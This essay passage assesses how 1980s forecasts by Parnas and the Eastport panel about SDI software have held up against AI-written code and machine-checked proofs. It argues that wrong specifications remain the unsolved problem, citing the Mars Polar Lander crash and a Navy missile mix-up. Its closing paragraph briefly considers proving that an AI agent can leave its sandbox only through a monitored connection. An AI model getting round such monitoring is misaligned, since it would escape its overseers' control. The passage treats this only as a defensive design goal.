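Parnas and the Eastport panel both made forecasts about software that people can now check. Parnas expected little help from AI, automatic programming or mathematical verification, and did not think 20 years of research would let him build the system. The panel was "certain" that choosing the right design mattered more than any advance in technology. It thought radical changes in how people develop software were impossible and saw little potential for growth in software technology.

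They were right for the period that mattered to SDI. Officials hoped to decide on deployment in the early 1990s, and no such breakthrough had arrived by then or by 2005, when Parnas's 20 years ended. Worden's plan to have AI write and debug the software would have failed. AI's ability to write software improved much later, and suddenly. In Leike's group at Anthropic, people wrote most of the research code by hand at the start of 2025, and a year later AI wrote almost all of it. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

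The panel had been much more hopeful about hardware, and recommended research into what programmers could do with massive computing power, such as animating programs as they ran and building better tools for finding errors. It was right about hardware. Forty years of faster chips made it possible to train large language models, which helped bring about the change in software that the panel had ruled out.

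Parnas's general claims have held up less well than his forecast for SDI. He wrote that automatic programming had always been a euphemism for programming in a somewhat higher-level language, and he expected programs produced from any other kind of description to be hopelessly inefficient. People now describe what they want in ordinary English and get efficient programs. He had also found no body of techniques that was unique to AI and carried over from one problem to the next, but today the same training methods produce models that write programs, translate and prove theorems. His main complaint about the rule-based AI of his time, that its behavior was "poorly understood and hard to predict", still applies to language models.

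Writing a large program is also different from showing that it works. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the claim in the title of *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and stressed the importance of independent evaluation. The Eastport panel had itself used an operating system as an example of software that can seem perfect until a heavy load exposes its faults. Cheap code makes it easier to produce a ten-million-line program, but the difficulty of producing one was never Parnas's main objection.

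Progress in verification is more relevant to Parnas's argument. The verified programs he had seen in 1985 were under 500 lines. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a correctness proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines. That was a great advance, but the missile defense software would have been more than 1,000 times as long. The seL4 proof also took years of expert work and assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

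AI has since made proofs much easier to find. In October 2026, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's AI refuted a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. In November, according to the researcher Sophie Huiberts, the company released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one of the main open problems in optimization. Both proofs passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Such checking removes another of Parnas's doubts, that long proofs are unreliable when only their author has read them. A proof checker is as reliable on long proofs as on short ones, and people need to trust only the small program that does the checking.

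If AI systems can prove deep theorems, they may soon be able to prove that programs with millions of lines of code meet their specifications. Most programming errors would then be avoidable, and a program's size might no longer be the obstacle it was in 1985.

### What a proof leaves open

Parnas also objected to verification because the specification may be wrong, and making proofs easier does not solve that problem. Suppose a programmer wants software to sort a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but a proof that the program meets its specification would not have revealed the omission.

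Experts can check the statement of a famous conjecture with some confidence, because it is short and they have discussed it for decades. The conjecture that OpenAI refuted in October is roughly that any method for solving a certain kind of logic problem takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. Missile defense software had no statement that was as short or as well studied. Its specification would have had to describe what a Soviet warhead looked like to an infrared sensor, and how it differed from a decoy that the Soviet Union had not yet designed. A proof could have shown that the software fired at every object that fit the description, but the attacker would have tried to build warheads that did not fit it.

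This kind of error has destroyed a spacecraft. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent in 1999, the movement produced brief signals, as the engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. Leveson explains that the legs and the software both met their requirements, and that the craft crashed because nobody had considered how the two would interact. In another case she describes, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at an aircraft ahead during a planned test. An antenna was in the way, so the software switched to a missile in a better position, which was live. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software was designed to switch missiles in that situation.

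AI can help with part of this problem. Parnas admitted that people often do not know what they require until they can try a working system. The Eastport panel therefore wanted specification languages that a computer could run, so that people could test a specification before anyone wrote the final program. AI now makes such trials easier to run, and it can search a specification for contradictions and missing cases. Leveson rejects the idea that engineers must build something before they can know what to build, at least where lives depend on it. Her warning is sound for anyone tempted to skip the analysis, but a trial version that controls nothing dangerous can also expose a bad requirement early. The lander's engineers might have caught their bad requirement by running the software with realistic signals from the legs, though the SDIO could not have used such trials to learn what the Soviet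 Union was going to do.

The problem is greater when the program is an AI model. Developers can state and perhaps prove narrow properties of the software around it, for example that an agent can send data out of its sandbox only through a monitored connection. Such proofs would be valuable. But nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything a general-purpose model might do, so nobody can yet state exactly what a proof of the model's safety would have to show.
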